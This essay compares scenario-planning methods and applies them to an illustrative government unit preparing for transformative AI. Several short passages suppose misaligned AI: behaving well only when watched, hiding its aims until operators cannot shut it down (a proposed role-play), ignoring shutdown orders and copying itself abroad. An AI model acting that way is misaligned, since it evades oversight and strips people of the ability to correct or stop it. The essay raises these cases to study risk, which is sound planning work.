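# Choosing a scenario-building method for the transition to transformative AI

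## Scenarios, forecasts and the three schools

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions about a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write several accounts of how events could unfold and ask what each would mean for a choice they have to make now. Military strategists, oil companies, government ministries and climate researchers have all used it. Its three main schools took shape in the United States, Britain and France between the 1950s and the 1970s. Intuitive logics builds a few narratives from a group's judgement about causes. La Prospective uses matrices of factors and actors to find possible futures and choose a desired one. Probabilistic modified trends assigns probabilities to events. All three are candidates for working out how the transition to very powerful AI might unfold and what to do about it beforehand, a task their founders did not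 have in mind.

### What a scenario is

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, usually written as one of a set. Writers in the field often complain that nobody agrees on a definition. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected 405 statements from the literature of the form "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words in them. They found considerable agreement. Most authors define a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future that deals with forces outside the planners' control and belongs to a set whose members differ meaningfully. However, Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on writers from intuitive logics, so the stress on plausibility and story partly reflects that school's preferences.

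Some scenarios describe only an end state, such as daily life in 2050, while others also describe the chain of events that leads there. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose 1967 definition is still the most familiar, required a scenario to show step by step how a situation might come about, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

Scenario builders vary the drivers from one scenario to the next. A driver is a factor that shapes the future in question and can take different states, such as the speed of AI progress, which might be slow, steady or explosive. No scenario includes every driver. In *Methods of future and scenario analysis* (German Development Institute, 2008), Hannah Kosow and Robert Gaßner insist that a scenario is a construct. Its builders use both evidence and subjective judgement to decide which factors count and how they interact,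 and they could always have combined the factors differently.

The price of oil can illustrate how a scenario differs from a prediction, a forecast and a plan. A prediction is a flat statement that a barrel will cost $40 in ten years. A forecast is an estimate with a method behind it, typically an extrapolation of past data, and it often comes with a range or a probability. A scenario is an account of how the price could get to $40, including which governments cut production, why, and what motorists and power companies do next. A plan is what an oil company decides to do in response. Shell, which has built scenarios since the early 1970s, warns readers that its scenarios are not expectations of what will probably happen, statements of what should happen, or its business plan.

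Pierre Wack, the economist who ran Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, made the classic case against relying on forecasts in *Scenarios* (1985). He argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which it usually does, and they fail when a major shift makes whole strategies obsolete. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

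In practice, the line between scenarios and forecasts is less clear. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) surveyed scenario techniques in *The current state of scenario development* and chose not to insist on a narrow definition, because practitioners use the word "scenario" for almost any description of an alternative future, including the output of forecasting methods. One of the three schools routinely attaches probabilities to its scenarios. Such a scenario still differs from a single forecast because it is one of several, and its user has to consider the others too.

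Scenarios also differ in the question they answer. Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, while normative scenarios deal with what should happen, so their builders set a goal and look for ways to reach it. *Scenario building*, a guide from the Paris foresight organisation Futuribles, gives the example of the French agency for ecological transition, which took carbon neutrality by 2050 as given and wrote four scenarios of how France might achieve it. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), by Lena Börjeson and colleagues, adds predictive scenarios, which address what will happen.

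The contrast between exploratory and normative scenarios conflates the direction of the reasoning with the builders' wishes. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, a doctoral thesis with a long history of the field, describes an older typology that separates them. Reasoning can run forward from the present or backward from an end state, and either kind of scenario can be neutral or value-laden. For example, a group studying AI might start from a disaster it wants to avoid and reason back to the conditions that would produce it. This requires the same discipline as reasoning back from a goal.

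### Where the schools came from

Two of the three schools go back to the RAND Corporation, a research group that grew out of a 1946 project of the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company. The Pentagon had to choose weapons systems years before they would be ready, without knowing what the political situation would be by then or what other countries would have built. Kahn, RAND's leading authority on civil defence in the 1950s, wrote scenarios of accidental nuclear war to show that military planning rested on wishful thinking. According to the magazine *strategy+business*, the writer Leo Rosten suggested calling these exercises "scenarios", Hollywood's old word for screenplays. Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* brought the work to a wide public in 1960. A year later he founded the Hudson Institute and turned to public policy.

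Shell came to Kahn's approach because its own planning did not look far enough ahead. In 1965 the company introduced a computer-driven planning system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered six years. That same year, with much less fanfare, it had a veteran planner named Ted Newland start Long-Term Studies, as Harvard Business Review (2013) recounts. A study of the year 2000 then concluded that the oil industry could not keep expanding as it had, and Shell asked a dozen of its companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. Wack, who was working for Shell in France, tried Kahn's method there. He took two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, and combined them into four scenarios.

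Wack found that combining obvious uncertainties produced simplistic, conflicting strategies that managers could not use. His later scenarios started from the interests of the main actors. Iran, for instance, had reasons to stop expanding output and push for higher prices. The scenarios also started from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges means high water at Benares some days later.

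According to Wack, who ran the project, this work prepared Shell's management for the possibility of the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. The episode made the method's reputation. Bradfield found that such insider accounts are typical, that practitioners wrote most of the literature, largely from anecdote, and that few empirical studies test the benefits they report. *Scenario planning*, a short history by SRI (formerly the Stanford Research Institute), presents SRI as among the first to formalise Kahn's technique for businesses and governments, and lists ARCO, DuPont and Shell among the companies that used its approach. Intuitive logics came out of Shell, SRI and a later consultancy, Global Business Network. It has since spread widely, and Bishop and colleagues lament that most practitioners consequently do not know that other techniques exist.

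Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND took a more numerical approach. In 1966 they devised cross-impact analysis as a forecasting game for the company Kaiser Aluminum. The method estimates how one event changes the probability of others. The Futures Group in Connecticut developed trend-impact analysis in the early 1970s. This method extrapolates a trend, then adjusts it for possible events, each with a probability and an effect over time. Gordon objected that ordinary extrapolation left out anything without precedent. These two techniques make up the probabilistic modified trends school.

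The French school began with the philosopher Gaston Berger, who founded a centre in the 1950s to study the country's long-term political and social future. He worked from the premise that people make the future and do not merely await it, and called his approach La Prospective. French national planners took it up in the 1960s. Michel Godet began in 1971 as an econometrician building energy forecasts for France's Atomic Energy Commission, but lost faith in them. From the mid-1970s on, he gave La Prospective a mathematical toolkit, with computer programs for ranking drivers, analysing actors' strategies and estimating the probability of scenarios, though he never saw the tools as the purpose of the work. In *Future memories*, Godet (2010) describes La Prospective as concerned more with desirable futures than with possible ones, and complains that futurists have "overdone scenarios and underdone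 projects", for which he accepts part of the blame.

In 1987 William Huss and Edward Honton identified three schools: intuitive logics, trend-impact analysis and cross-impact analysis. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The origins and evolution of scenario techniques in long range business planning*, merged the two numerical techniques into one school, probabilistic modified trends, and added the French school, La Prospective, which Huss and Honton had not mentioned. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, associates each school with a different criterion for scenarios: plausibility in intuitive logics, preference in La Prospective and probability in probabilistic modified trends. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, still treat these as the three dominant schools.

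The three-school classification describes traditions more than what people do in a given project. Bishop and colleagues object that trend-impact and cross-impact analysis have little in common beyond their inventors and their use of numbers. Godet's program for scenario probabilities is a form of cross-impact analysis, and Bradfield calls La Prospective a blend of the other two schools. Futuribles, which belongs to the French tradition, teaches the English-speaking world's two-axis technique alongside its own more elaborate one. Practitioners mix methods from different schools, and someone planning for AI can too. The distinction is still useful because each school relies on a different kind of knowledge: a group's sense of how causes work, a map of who wants what, or a record of past trends together with experts' probabilities.

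### What an AI transition demands of them

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It need not think like a person or have any particular design. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down AI systems; definitions differ on whether people could regain control afterwards. A society might go through the transition to transformative AI without losing control of AI systems. Scenario builders who assume from the start that control will hold, or that it will fail, have fixed one of their most important drivers.

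Four features of such a transition would strain any scenario method.

The transition to transformative AI has no close precedent. The industrial revolution gives a sense of scale, but its machines did not make decisions. The lack of a precedent matters to all three schools. Trend methods need a historical series to extrapolate. Bradfield cites several leading practitioners of intuitive logics who hold that scenario builders must first understand how the forces involved have interacted in the past, and Godet says much the same of La Prospective. Scenarios are still possible without a precedent, since Kahn had no nuclear war between superpowers to study either. But their builders have little to check them against and must base more of the content on assumptions.

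AI can also feed back into AI research. If AI systems do part of the work of designing their successors, faster progress leads to even faster progress, at least until something else, such as computing power or the time experiments take, becomes the bottleneck. In Wack's river example, rain in the hills causes the flood at Benares, but the flood does not cause more rain. With feedback, the speed of AI progress is both a cause and a result, and drivers that looked separate begin to move together. This is a problem for the two-axis technique, which needs independent axes, and a bigger one for an extrapolated curve, whose slope depends on how far along it the world already is. A fast transition could also make the scenarios out of date before they are finished, since Futuribles allows four months to a year for its most thorough technique.

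AI systems may also act strategically, choosing what to do based on how people are likely to respond. Scenario builders are used to strategic actors. Wack could work out Iran's likely oil policy because its reserves and production were known and its interests followed from them. Builders may not be able to infer an AI system's aims in this way, and a system that behaves well in testing might do so because its developers are watching. Builders have to decide whether to treat AI as a technology, whose state is one driver among others, or as an actor that makes its own moves. Those who never consider the question treat it as a technology by default.

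Finally, some outcomes may be irreversible. Shell was able to learn by trial because it kept its old planning system running for the first year of the experiment. It found its early scenarios useless for decisions and wrote better ones. If people permanently lose control of AI systems, they will not have another chance to improve their scenarios. This makes it riskier to reject scenarios with the plausibility test. Kahn and Wiener remarked that history tends to produce scenarios "that most observers would find implausible", so a group that drops a scenario because it sounds far-fetched may be dropping an outcome that nobody could undo. But if high stakes are enough to justify including a scenario, any catastrophe qualifies, and the set gives decision-makers no guidance about which ones to prepare for.

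## Setting the decision and the tests a scenario set must pass

Planners can settle which scenarios belong in a set by looking at the decision it will inform, but not by looking at high stakes alone. Whether a few companies or many build advanced AI may matter a great deal to a competition regulator but hardly at all to a hospital planning for software failure. Planners who pick a method before identifying the decision cannot tell which differences between futures are worth writing about. They need to know who is choosing, among which options, and what would count as success.

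Standard decision theory offers limited help with structuring a decision. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that engineers and operational researchers pay more attention to this task than decision theorists do. Uncertainty is deep when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. Both kinds of uncertainty apply to the transition to transformative AI.

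### What forecasts can contribute

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews the main forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasters have moved their dates sharply earlier, but the dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year before, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. In RAND's 2024 exercises on responding to AGI, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

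Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating them as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and AI planners could do the same. The review also recommends conditional questions, such as how the pace of AI progress would change under a different level of investment or a diplomatic agreement. These are more useful because a minister who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still does not know whether any particular action would change that chance.

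Planners also need to know when to reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long-timeline plans if, for example, AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or do more than half of AI research. They advise against tying a fixed response to such indicators, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy.

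The review synthesizes other people's work, and language models drafted most of its text for the researchers to check and revise. Its main recommendation is that governments favour investments that pay off in every scenario, such as technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. But Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of these preparations would not be ready in time. An investment can therefore look robust only because the scenario set omits the case where it arrives too late.

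Corin Katzke made a stronger case against relying on forecasts in a 2024 essay for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but transformative AI has no precedent. In one analysis of yes-or-no questions about AI, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus had an error score of 0.207, where perfect foresight scores 0 and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. In a forecasting tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months without converging.

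A reader objected to the tournament evidence, citing a participant who had noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning. This weakens the inference from this tournament to forecasting in general, but the precedents are still missing.

Katzke proposes scenario planning as a complement. He builds scenarios from strategic parameters, Matthijs Maas's term for features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate or feasible. These are drivers chosen for their bearing on a decision. One actor may be able to change a parameter that another must treat as fixed. Parameters also have to be considered together, because the best value of one can depend on another. If alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend) turns out to be easy, an earlier arrival of AGI might be better, even though AGI in 20 years may seem preferable to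 AGI in five when timing is considered alone. The exercises Katzke reviews use anywhere from one parameter to more than a dozen.

Katzke uses threat models and theories of victory to judge a strategy within a scenario. A threat model describes a route to existential catastrophe, which for him includes permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction. He sorts these routes into deliberate misuse, competitive pressure, accidents, and AI systems pursuing goals their operators do not share. A theory of victory describes a route to avoiding catastrophe, such as an international regime that prevents unsafe development. Katzke thinks theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many.

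Katzke wants a theory of victory to be plausible, guide action and be sustainable, meaning that risk keeps falling over time. A constant 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe compounds to about 63 per cent over a century. A commenter replied that a constant risk would be acceptable if it were low enough, say one expected catastrophe in many millions of years, and that nearly all the difficulty lies in reaching that level. Katzke agreed that a low enough constant risk would be acceptable, but doubted that nearly all the difficulty lies in reaching it. He suggested that nuclear risk may have been acceptable after the fall of the Soviet Union only if it kept falling, which it did not.

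Katzke also argued that scenarios built from clusters of expert forecasts are only as good as the forecasts. The objection was that experts who disagree about dates can still agree on how one development affects another, so the clusters could be more reliable than the dates. Katzke granted this in principle but noted that 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and he had seen no evidence that experts agree on enough of them.

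Scenario planning still requires forecasts. As Katzke acknowledges, most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely. But scenarios can narrow down the questions that need a forecast.

### An illustrative decision

Later sections apply each method to the following illustrative case. In 2027 a government unit responsible for AI risk has the money and staff to pursue only one of three options. It can monitor AI capabilities and incidents and put off further action. It can build emergency capacity: response teams, legal powers to shut down AI systems, and backup arrangements for running essential services without them. Or it can seek binding international limits on the most dangerous AI development. A real unit would probably combine these, but limiting it to one makes it easier to see how each scenario affects the choice.

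Five drivers shape the outcome, each with two states:

- **Automated AI research:** AI systems do most of the work of AI research, or people still do.
- **Alignment methods:** the available methods are adequate for the most capable systems, or they are not.
- **Concentration of developers:** a few organisations can build the most capable systems, or many can.
- **US–China relations:** the two governments are willing to make and keep an agreement on AI, or they are rivals.
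- **AI autonomy in critical systems:** AI runs power grids, hospitals and payment networks with little human involvement, or people stay in charge of them.

Five drivers with two states each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and three states each would give 243. The two-state version is crude, since alignment methods might work for some systems and fail for others, but a reader can check all 32 combinations by hand.

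US–China relations are awkward to use as a driver because the third option is partly an attempt to change them. The driver here is the two governments' willingness to reach an agreement, which the unit cannot create by itself. Monitoring has no theory of victory of its own, because it reduces risk only if somebody acts on what the unit finds.

### Four tests for a set of scenarios

The table gives four of the 32 combinations. The payoffs are illustrative scores from 0 to 10 for how much each option reduces the harm from AI, after allowing for its cost. The best option is in bold.

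| | Race | Thaw | Tangle | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | automated | automated | human-led | human-led |
| Alignment methods | inadequate | inadequate | adequate | adequate |
| Developers | few | few | many | few |
| US–China relations | rivalry | cooperation | rivalry | cooperation |
| AI autonomy in critical systems | low | low | high | low |
| *Payoff of monitoring* | 1 | 1 | 4 | **8** |
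| *Payoff of emergency capacity* | **6** | 5 | **7** | 6 |
| *Payoff of binding limits* | 3 | **9** | 2 | 5 |

The first test is internal consistency. A scenario's driver states must be able to hold at the same time, and its events must be able to follow from one another. Planners should remove contradictions but keep combinations that are merely odd. In Tangle, for example, power companies hand their grids over to AI while AI laboratories still depend on human researchers, which is unusual but possible.

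A set must also cover the range of possible combinations. Four scenarios are an eighth of the 32 possible, but which combinations the set omits matters more than the fraction. Thaw and Tangle differ in all five drivers, so those two include every state of every driver. Including every pairing of states from any two drivers takes at least six scenarios, and the four in the table miss several pairings. None combines automated AI research with adequate alignment methods, so a reader could easily conclude that fast progress always outruns alignment. More scenarios would close such gaps, but Carlsen and Talebian, who found fairly good diversity in the sets they assessed, raise the possibility that covering more futures also adds redundancy.

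Decision-relevant diversity is the degree to which the scenarios in a set favour different choices. Race and Tangle differ in four drivers. In Race, a few companies are automating AI research without knowing how to control the results. In Tangle, alignment methods work, but AI from many suppliers runs essential services, and errors or sabotage cause outages. Building emergency capacity is still the best option in both. Race and Thaw differ only in US–China relations, but the unit should build emergency capacity in Race and seek binding limits in Thaw.

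The simplest measure of this diversity is the number of options that are best in at least one scenario. Race and Tangle together score one, Race and Thaw together score two, and the full set scores three. But this count doesn't measure how much better the best option is. A better measure uses regret, the gap between an option's payoff in a scenario and the payoff of the best option there. The unit loses 4 points if it prepares for Race and gets Thaw, 3 if it prepares for Thaw and gets Race, and none if it prepares for Tangle and gets Race.

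A decision-maker can also use regret to choose an option, by taking the one whose worst regret is smallest. This is the minimax regret rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to 100 climate policies, each optimal under a different version of a climate-economy model. In the table, the worst regret is 8 for monitoring, 4 for emergency capacity and 5 for binding limits, so the rule selects emergency capacity. The result is fragile, because if emergency capacity scored 3 in Thaw instead of 5, its worst regret would rise to 6 and the rule would select binding limits.

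With probabilities, the unit could compare average payoffs instead. Suppose only Race and Thaw are possible, and *p* is the probability of Thaw. The average payoff is then 6 − *p* for emergency capacity and 3 + 6*p* for binding limits, so limits are better once *p* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The unit therefore only needs to judge whether the chance of US–China cooperation is above or below 43 per cent.

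Payoffs depend on values as well as facts. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently. A unit that feared the abuse of emergency powers would score that option lower. A scenario set that is diverse for one decision-maker might therefore not be diverse for another.

The last test is traceability of assumptions. A reader should be able to find the evidence or judgement behind each important claim and see whether the builders varied it. A hidden assumption is a claim that the set depends on but its builders neither state nor vary. For example, the payoffs for emergency capacity depend on the hidden assumption that AI systems will shut down when the unit orders it, which people can no longer count on in a loss of control. Builders also need to vary the assumptions they state.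 Sarma and colleagues say that they largely assume AI investment and progress will continue, and they mention a possible slump but do not develop it as a scenario.

Varying an assumption that everyone has held fixed can reverse a conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, and both assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper et al., 2013) describes how RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100 per cent of losses, along with 16 other factors. Renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any payment level above zero.

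### Choosing scenarios by distance or by failure

Even a small case has too many combinations to present in full. Planners can choose among them by distance, which in its simplest version is the number of drivers in which two scenarios differ. With five two-state drivers, at most four scenarios can all differ from one another in at least three drivers. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg) develops a more general method for making sets as diverse as possible. It applies the method to the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and finds that they were not maximally diverse.

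Choosing scenarios by distance guards against a set that clusters around business as usual, and it can be used before anyone has proposed a policy, so it suits scenarios that many different users will share. It can mislead when the scenarios are for a single decision, because it counts every driver equally. A planner using it would choose Race and Tangle over Race and Thaw, and would give the unit two scenarios that support the same action.

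The alternative is to start from a policy and look for the conditions under which it fails. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, works this way. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents it as a way to make better decisions without making better predictions. Analysts and decision-makers first agree on goals, options and uncertainties. The analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions and search the results for the conditions under which the policy fails. The decision-makers revise the policy, and the cycle repeats until they settle on one that performs well across a wide range of futures.

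Lempert and colleagues describe a Californian water agency whose 2005 plan relied on more groundwater and recycled water but ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan under 200 sets of assumptions. It failed in about 120 of them, meaning that costs were at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only in combination: less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water. When RAND added a review every five years, with corrective action if supply fell too far behind demand, failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25.

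Scenario discovery finds such combinations. Analysts mark the model runs of interest, usually those where a policy fails, and an algorithm looks for a simple rule that identifies them (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*). The most common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes the thin slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the rest.

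The illustrative case is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose that monitoring fails whenever alignment methods are inadequate and AI either automates AI research or runs critical systems with high autonomy. That happens in 12 of the 32 combinations. The rule "alignment methods are inadequate" picks out 16 combinations, including all 12 failures. If the unit adds "and AI research is automated", the rule picks out eight combinations, all of them failures, but misses the other four failures. Analysts call the share of all failures that a rule picks out its coverage, which is different from coverage of the possible combinations. They call the share of failures among the combinations it picks out its density. The shorter rule has 100 per cent coverage and 75 per cent density, while the longer one has 67 per cent coverage and 100 per cent density. A rule with more conditions might do better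 on both, but ter Horst and colleagues list ease of interpretation as a third criterion, since people have to use the result.

Scenarios chosen this way depend on the policy under test. Scenarios that expose the weakness of monitoring may reveal little about binding limits, so the unit would have to repeat the search for each option. The search might also miss futures that would suggest an option nobody had thought of, so some researchers combine the two approaches. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) does this for infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, adding selection criteria one at a time to show how each alters the choice. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) selected scenarios for both policy relevance and diversity, then searched for strategies under them. The strategies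 they found were more robust than those found using a single reference scenario.

Robust decision making is harder to apply to AI than to water. The Californian agency could run a model of rainfall, aquifers and demand, but no tested model connects the five drivers here to the success of a treaty or an emergency team. The unit would have to judge for itself where each option fails, as in the monitoring rule above, and record its reasons. It can still start, as the agency did, with the option it prefers and then write scenarios in which that option would fail. The agency's other remedy, a plan that adapts to new information, works only if the information arrives in time to act on it. A review every five years suits an aquifer, but in Race, where AI systems are doing most of the research on their successors, the unit could miss the whole transition between two reviews.

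## Building scenarios by intuitive logics

Without a tested model, the unit has to rely on judgement, and intuitive logics is a way to organise the judgement of a group. Participants list whatever could shape the future they care about, reduce the list to two main uncertainties, and write a story for each combination of outcomes. They need no data series or software, which makes the method attractive for a subject without precedent.

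### From agenda to four stories

In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide the standard process into eight stages. The group first sets the agenda, including the issue of concern and the date the scenarios should reach. For the unit, the issue is harm from AI, and the date might be 2035.

In the second stage, participants write down driving forces, one per sticky note, first individually and then as a group. An example about local government and online communities has at least 124 notes, ranging from free internet access in community buildings to how quickly IT systems go out of date. In the third stage, participants sort the notes into clusters and name them. For example, interest rates, land zoning and demand for buy-to-rent property go into a cluster called "level of growth in inner city housing". The unit's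 five drivers are clusters of this kind. Notes about chip supply, the length of experiments and the share of code that AI writes would all belong in the automated AI research cluster.

Fourth, the group gives each cluster two outcomes that are extreme but still highly plausible. Fifth, it charts the clusters by impact on the issue and by predictability. The two clusters that best combine high impact with low predictability become the axes. Suppose the unit's participants choose automated AI research and US–China relations. Sixth, they combine the extreme outcomes of these two to frame four scenarios, one in each quadrant. Seventh, they broadly describe each quadrant. Eighth, sub-groups write the storylines, with key events in order and a reason for each.

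Race, Thaw, Tangle and Calm are one possible result:

| | US–China rivalry | US–China cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does most AI research** | *Race:* inadequate alignment, few developers, low autonomy in critical systems | *Thaw:* inadequate alignment, few developers, low autonomy |
| **People do most AI research** | *Tangle:* adequate alignment, many developers, high autonomy | *Calm:* adequate alignment, few developers, low autonomy |

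The storyline for Tangle might begin with a price war among AI suppliers in 2028. By 2031, power companies that still employ human controllers cannot compete, and in 2033 a faulty update blacks out two regions. The group can then judge its options in a grid with a row for each option and a column for each scenario, like the payoff table in the illustrative case.

### Eight versions of every quadrant

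The two axes fix two of the five drivers. The other three can be combined in 2³ = 8 ways in each quadrant, so a group that writes one story per quadrant has picked one of 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sets. Groups rarely make this choice openly. For example, someone drafting a story in the seventh stage writes that slow progress gave researchers time to get alignment right, and the others accept this as reasonable.

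The unit's set contains exactly this assumption. Alignment methods are inadequate in both scenarios with automated research and adequate in both without it. Half of the 32 combinations break this pattern, and the set includes none of them. Eight of these have slow progress and inadequate alignment. Slow progress gives researchers more time, but they may spend it on other problems, or alignment may be too hard to solve in that time. Meanwhile, hospitals and power companies could keep installing systems that nobody can reliably control.

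One of these missing scenarios, which we can call Drift, is the same as Calm except that alignment methods are inadequate and AI runs critical systems with little human involvement. Suppose monitoring scores 2 in Drift, emergency capacity 6 and binding limits 8. Drift and Calm belong to the same quadrant, so a group using the same axes could write either. Monitoring is the best option in one of the four scenarios if the set includes Calm, but in none if Drift replaces it, and the unit would then probably drop monitoring.

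Choosing different axes would change which scenarios are left out, but some would still be missing. If the unit used automated research and alignment, one quadrant would have to combine slow progress with inadequate alignment. But Race and Thaw would then share a quadrant, and the writer would have to leave one out, although they call for different options. Five drivers give ten possible pairs of axes, and each pair leaves the writer to set the other three drivers. With five drivers, a group can go through all eight versions of each quadrant and check whether the best option changes, but with ten two-state drivers, each quadrant would have 256 versions.

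### Who is in the room

Every step depends on the participants. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, by George Wright and Paul Goodwin, found weaknesses in how scenario methods cope with poor framing, bias and mistaken ideas about causes. These problems could easily distort the ranking of clusters. If most of the unit's participants are confident that alignment research is on track, they will place it among the predictable drivers, so it will not become an axis and the storylines will probably treat alignment as solved.

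Wright and Cairns (2020), in *Does the facilitator of a scenario development activity need substantive knowledge*, argue that a facilitator's active involvement throughout matters more than knowledge of the topic, though an assistant from the host organisation who knows the topic is useful. A facilitator without that knowledge may not notice a technical assumption that all the participants share, which makes the choice of participants more important.

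One remedy is an exercise, described by Wright and colleagues, in which people from outside the scenario team each play a stakeholder and say how they would react to an event in the story. The team adds the reactions to the storyline, shares it with all the players and repeats the process until they want to stop. The unit could recruit people to play a Chinese ministry, an AI developer and a power company.

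Somebody should also play an AI system, so that the group doesn't treat AI as a technology by default, but a human player will tend to give the system human motives. The unit could run the exercise twice, instructing the player to obey the system's operators in one run and to hide the system's aims until the operators can no longer shut it down in the other. If the story changes completely between runs, it depended on an assumption about the system's aims that the group should state.

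Another repair is to organise disagreement. Sub-groups, each as varied as possible, develop one scenario each, present it, and then criticise the other scenarios or propose alternative developments. Drift, for example, could easily come up as an alternative to Calm. People who have worked together all week may still share the same blind spots, so Wright and colleagues suggest an optional last round in which affected outsiders read and criticise the storylines.

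### Axes that move together

The two-axis chart gives every quadrant the same space, whether or not the axes are independent. Suppose automated and human-led research are equally likely, as are rivalry and cooperation. If the two drivers are independent, each quadrant has a 25 per cent chance. But if automated research makes rivalry 90 per cent likely, because each government fears the other's lead, the chance of Thaw, which combines automated research with cooperation, is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. Automated research could instead make cooperation more likely, if it alarmed both governments enough.

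A defender of the method can reply that it does not require the quadrants to be equally likely, and that an improbable future may be the one most worth preparing for. This reply holds if the quadrant is possible and its story explains why the two outcomes occur together. The story for Thaw, for example, must explain why the governments cooperate while research is accelerating, perhaps because an AI accident harms both countries. Once the group writes this down, a reader can see that Thaw depends on the accident, and the unit can ask whether it would have time to negotiate afterwards.

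### Causes of one kind

Workshop participants usually link driving forces with arrows without asking what kind of influence each arrow represents. Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method*, argue that the standard approach therefore concentrates on what Aristotle called efficient causes, the events or agents that bring a change about. They offer a step-by-step method that also covers his other three kinds of cause. For a house, the builders are the efficient cause, the bricks are the material cause, the design is the formal cause, and the purpose, shelter, is the final cause.

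In a scenario about AI autonomy in critical systems, an efficient cause might be a blackout that persuades a power company to hand control of its grid to AI. The material causes would include cheap computing power and sensors on every line. A formal cause might be market rules that reward whoever responds fastest, and the final cause could be the company's wish to cut costs. If the group considers only the blackout, it will conclude that preventing blackouts keeps people in charge. Adding the market rules lets it see that the company would probably have automated anyway. The final cause is the hardest to establish for an AI system that acts strategically, because its developers may not know what it is aiming at.

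Other proposed repairs add social structure and history to the analysis. In *Scenario planning with a sociological eye*, MacKay and Stoyanova (2016) drew on Scotland's 2014 independence referendum to argue that social structures both limit and enable actors, and that the interaction between structures and actors shapes which futures can emerge. In *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) proposed making historical analysis central to the process. The history of electrification may help the unit judge how fast power companies adopt AI, but not how an AI system would respond to a shutdown order.

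All these additions make the stories richer, but they also produce more drivers than a chart with two axes can show. A group that takes causes more seriously may therefore worsen its bundling problem unless it also changes how it selects scenarios.

### Working backwards from failure

Wright and colleagues concede that standard scenarios tend to be plausible but not very surprising. Participants reason forward from the present, using familiar causes and issues already in the news. Wright and Goodwin's backwards logic method starts with the organisation's objectives instead. Participants imagine extreme success and extreme failure on each objective, then list what could cause each outcome. Next they ask whether either outcome could plausibly be more extreme, and if they think not, they must write down why.

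The unit's emergency team exists to limit harm, so an extreme failure would be for it to order a shutdown and the AI systems to keep running. The companies might have no staff left who can run the grid by hand, or the systems might have copied themselves to computers abroad. Asking how this failure could happen exposes the assumption that a shutdown order will work. That assumption might never have come up in reasoning forward from AI research and US–China relations.

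Wright and colleagues list only one of the enhancements they review, multi-attribute value analysis, under the aim of improving decisions. For each objective, the group ranks every pairing of an option with a scenario from best to worst, then adds up the ranks for each option. The unit has one objective and 12 pairings. If 1 is the best rank and ties are averaged, emergency capacity totals 18.5, binding limits 26.5 and monitoring 33, so emergency capacity wins by 8 points. With Drift in place of Calm, the totals are 18, 20.5 and 39.5. Emergency capacity still wins, but the writer's unstated choice within one quadrant has cut its lead over binding limits to 2.5 points.

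### Plausibility instead of probability

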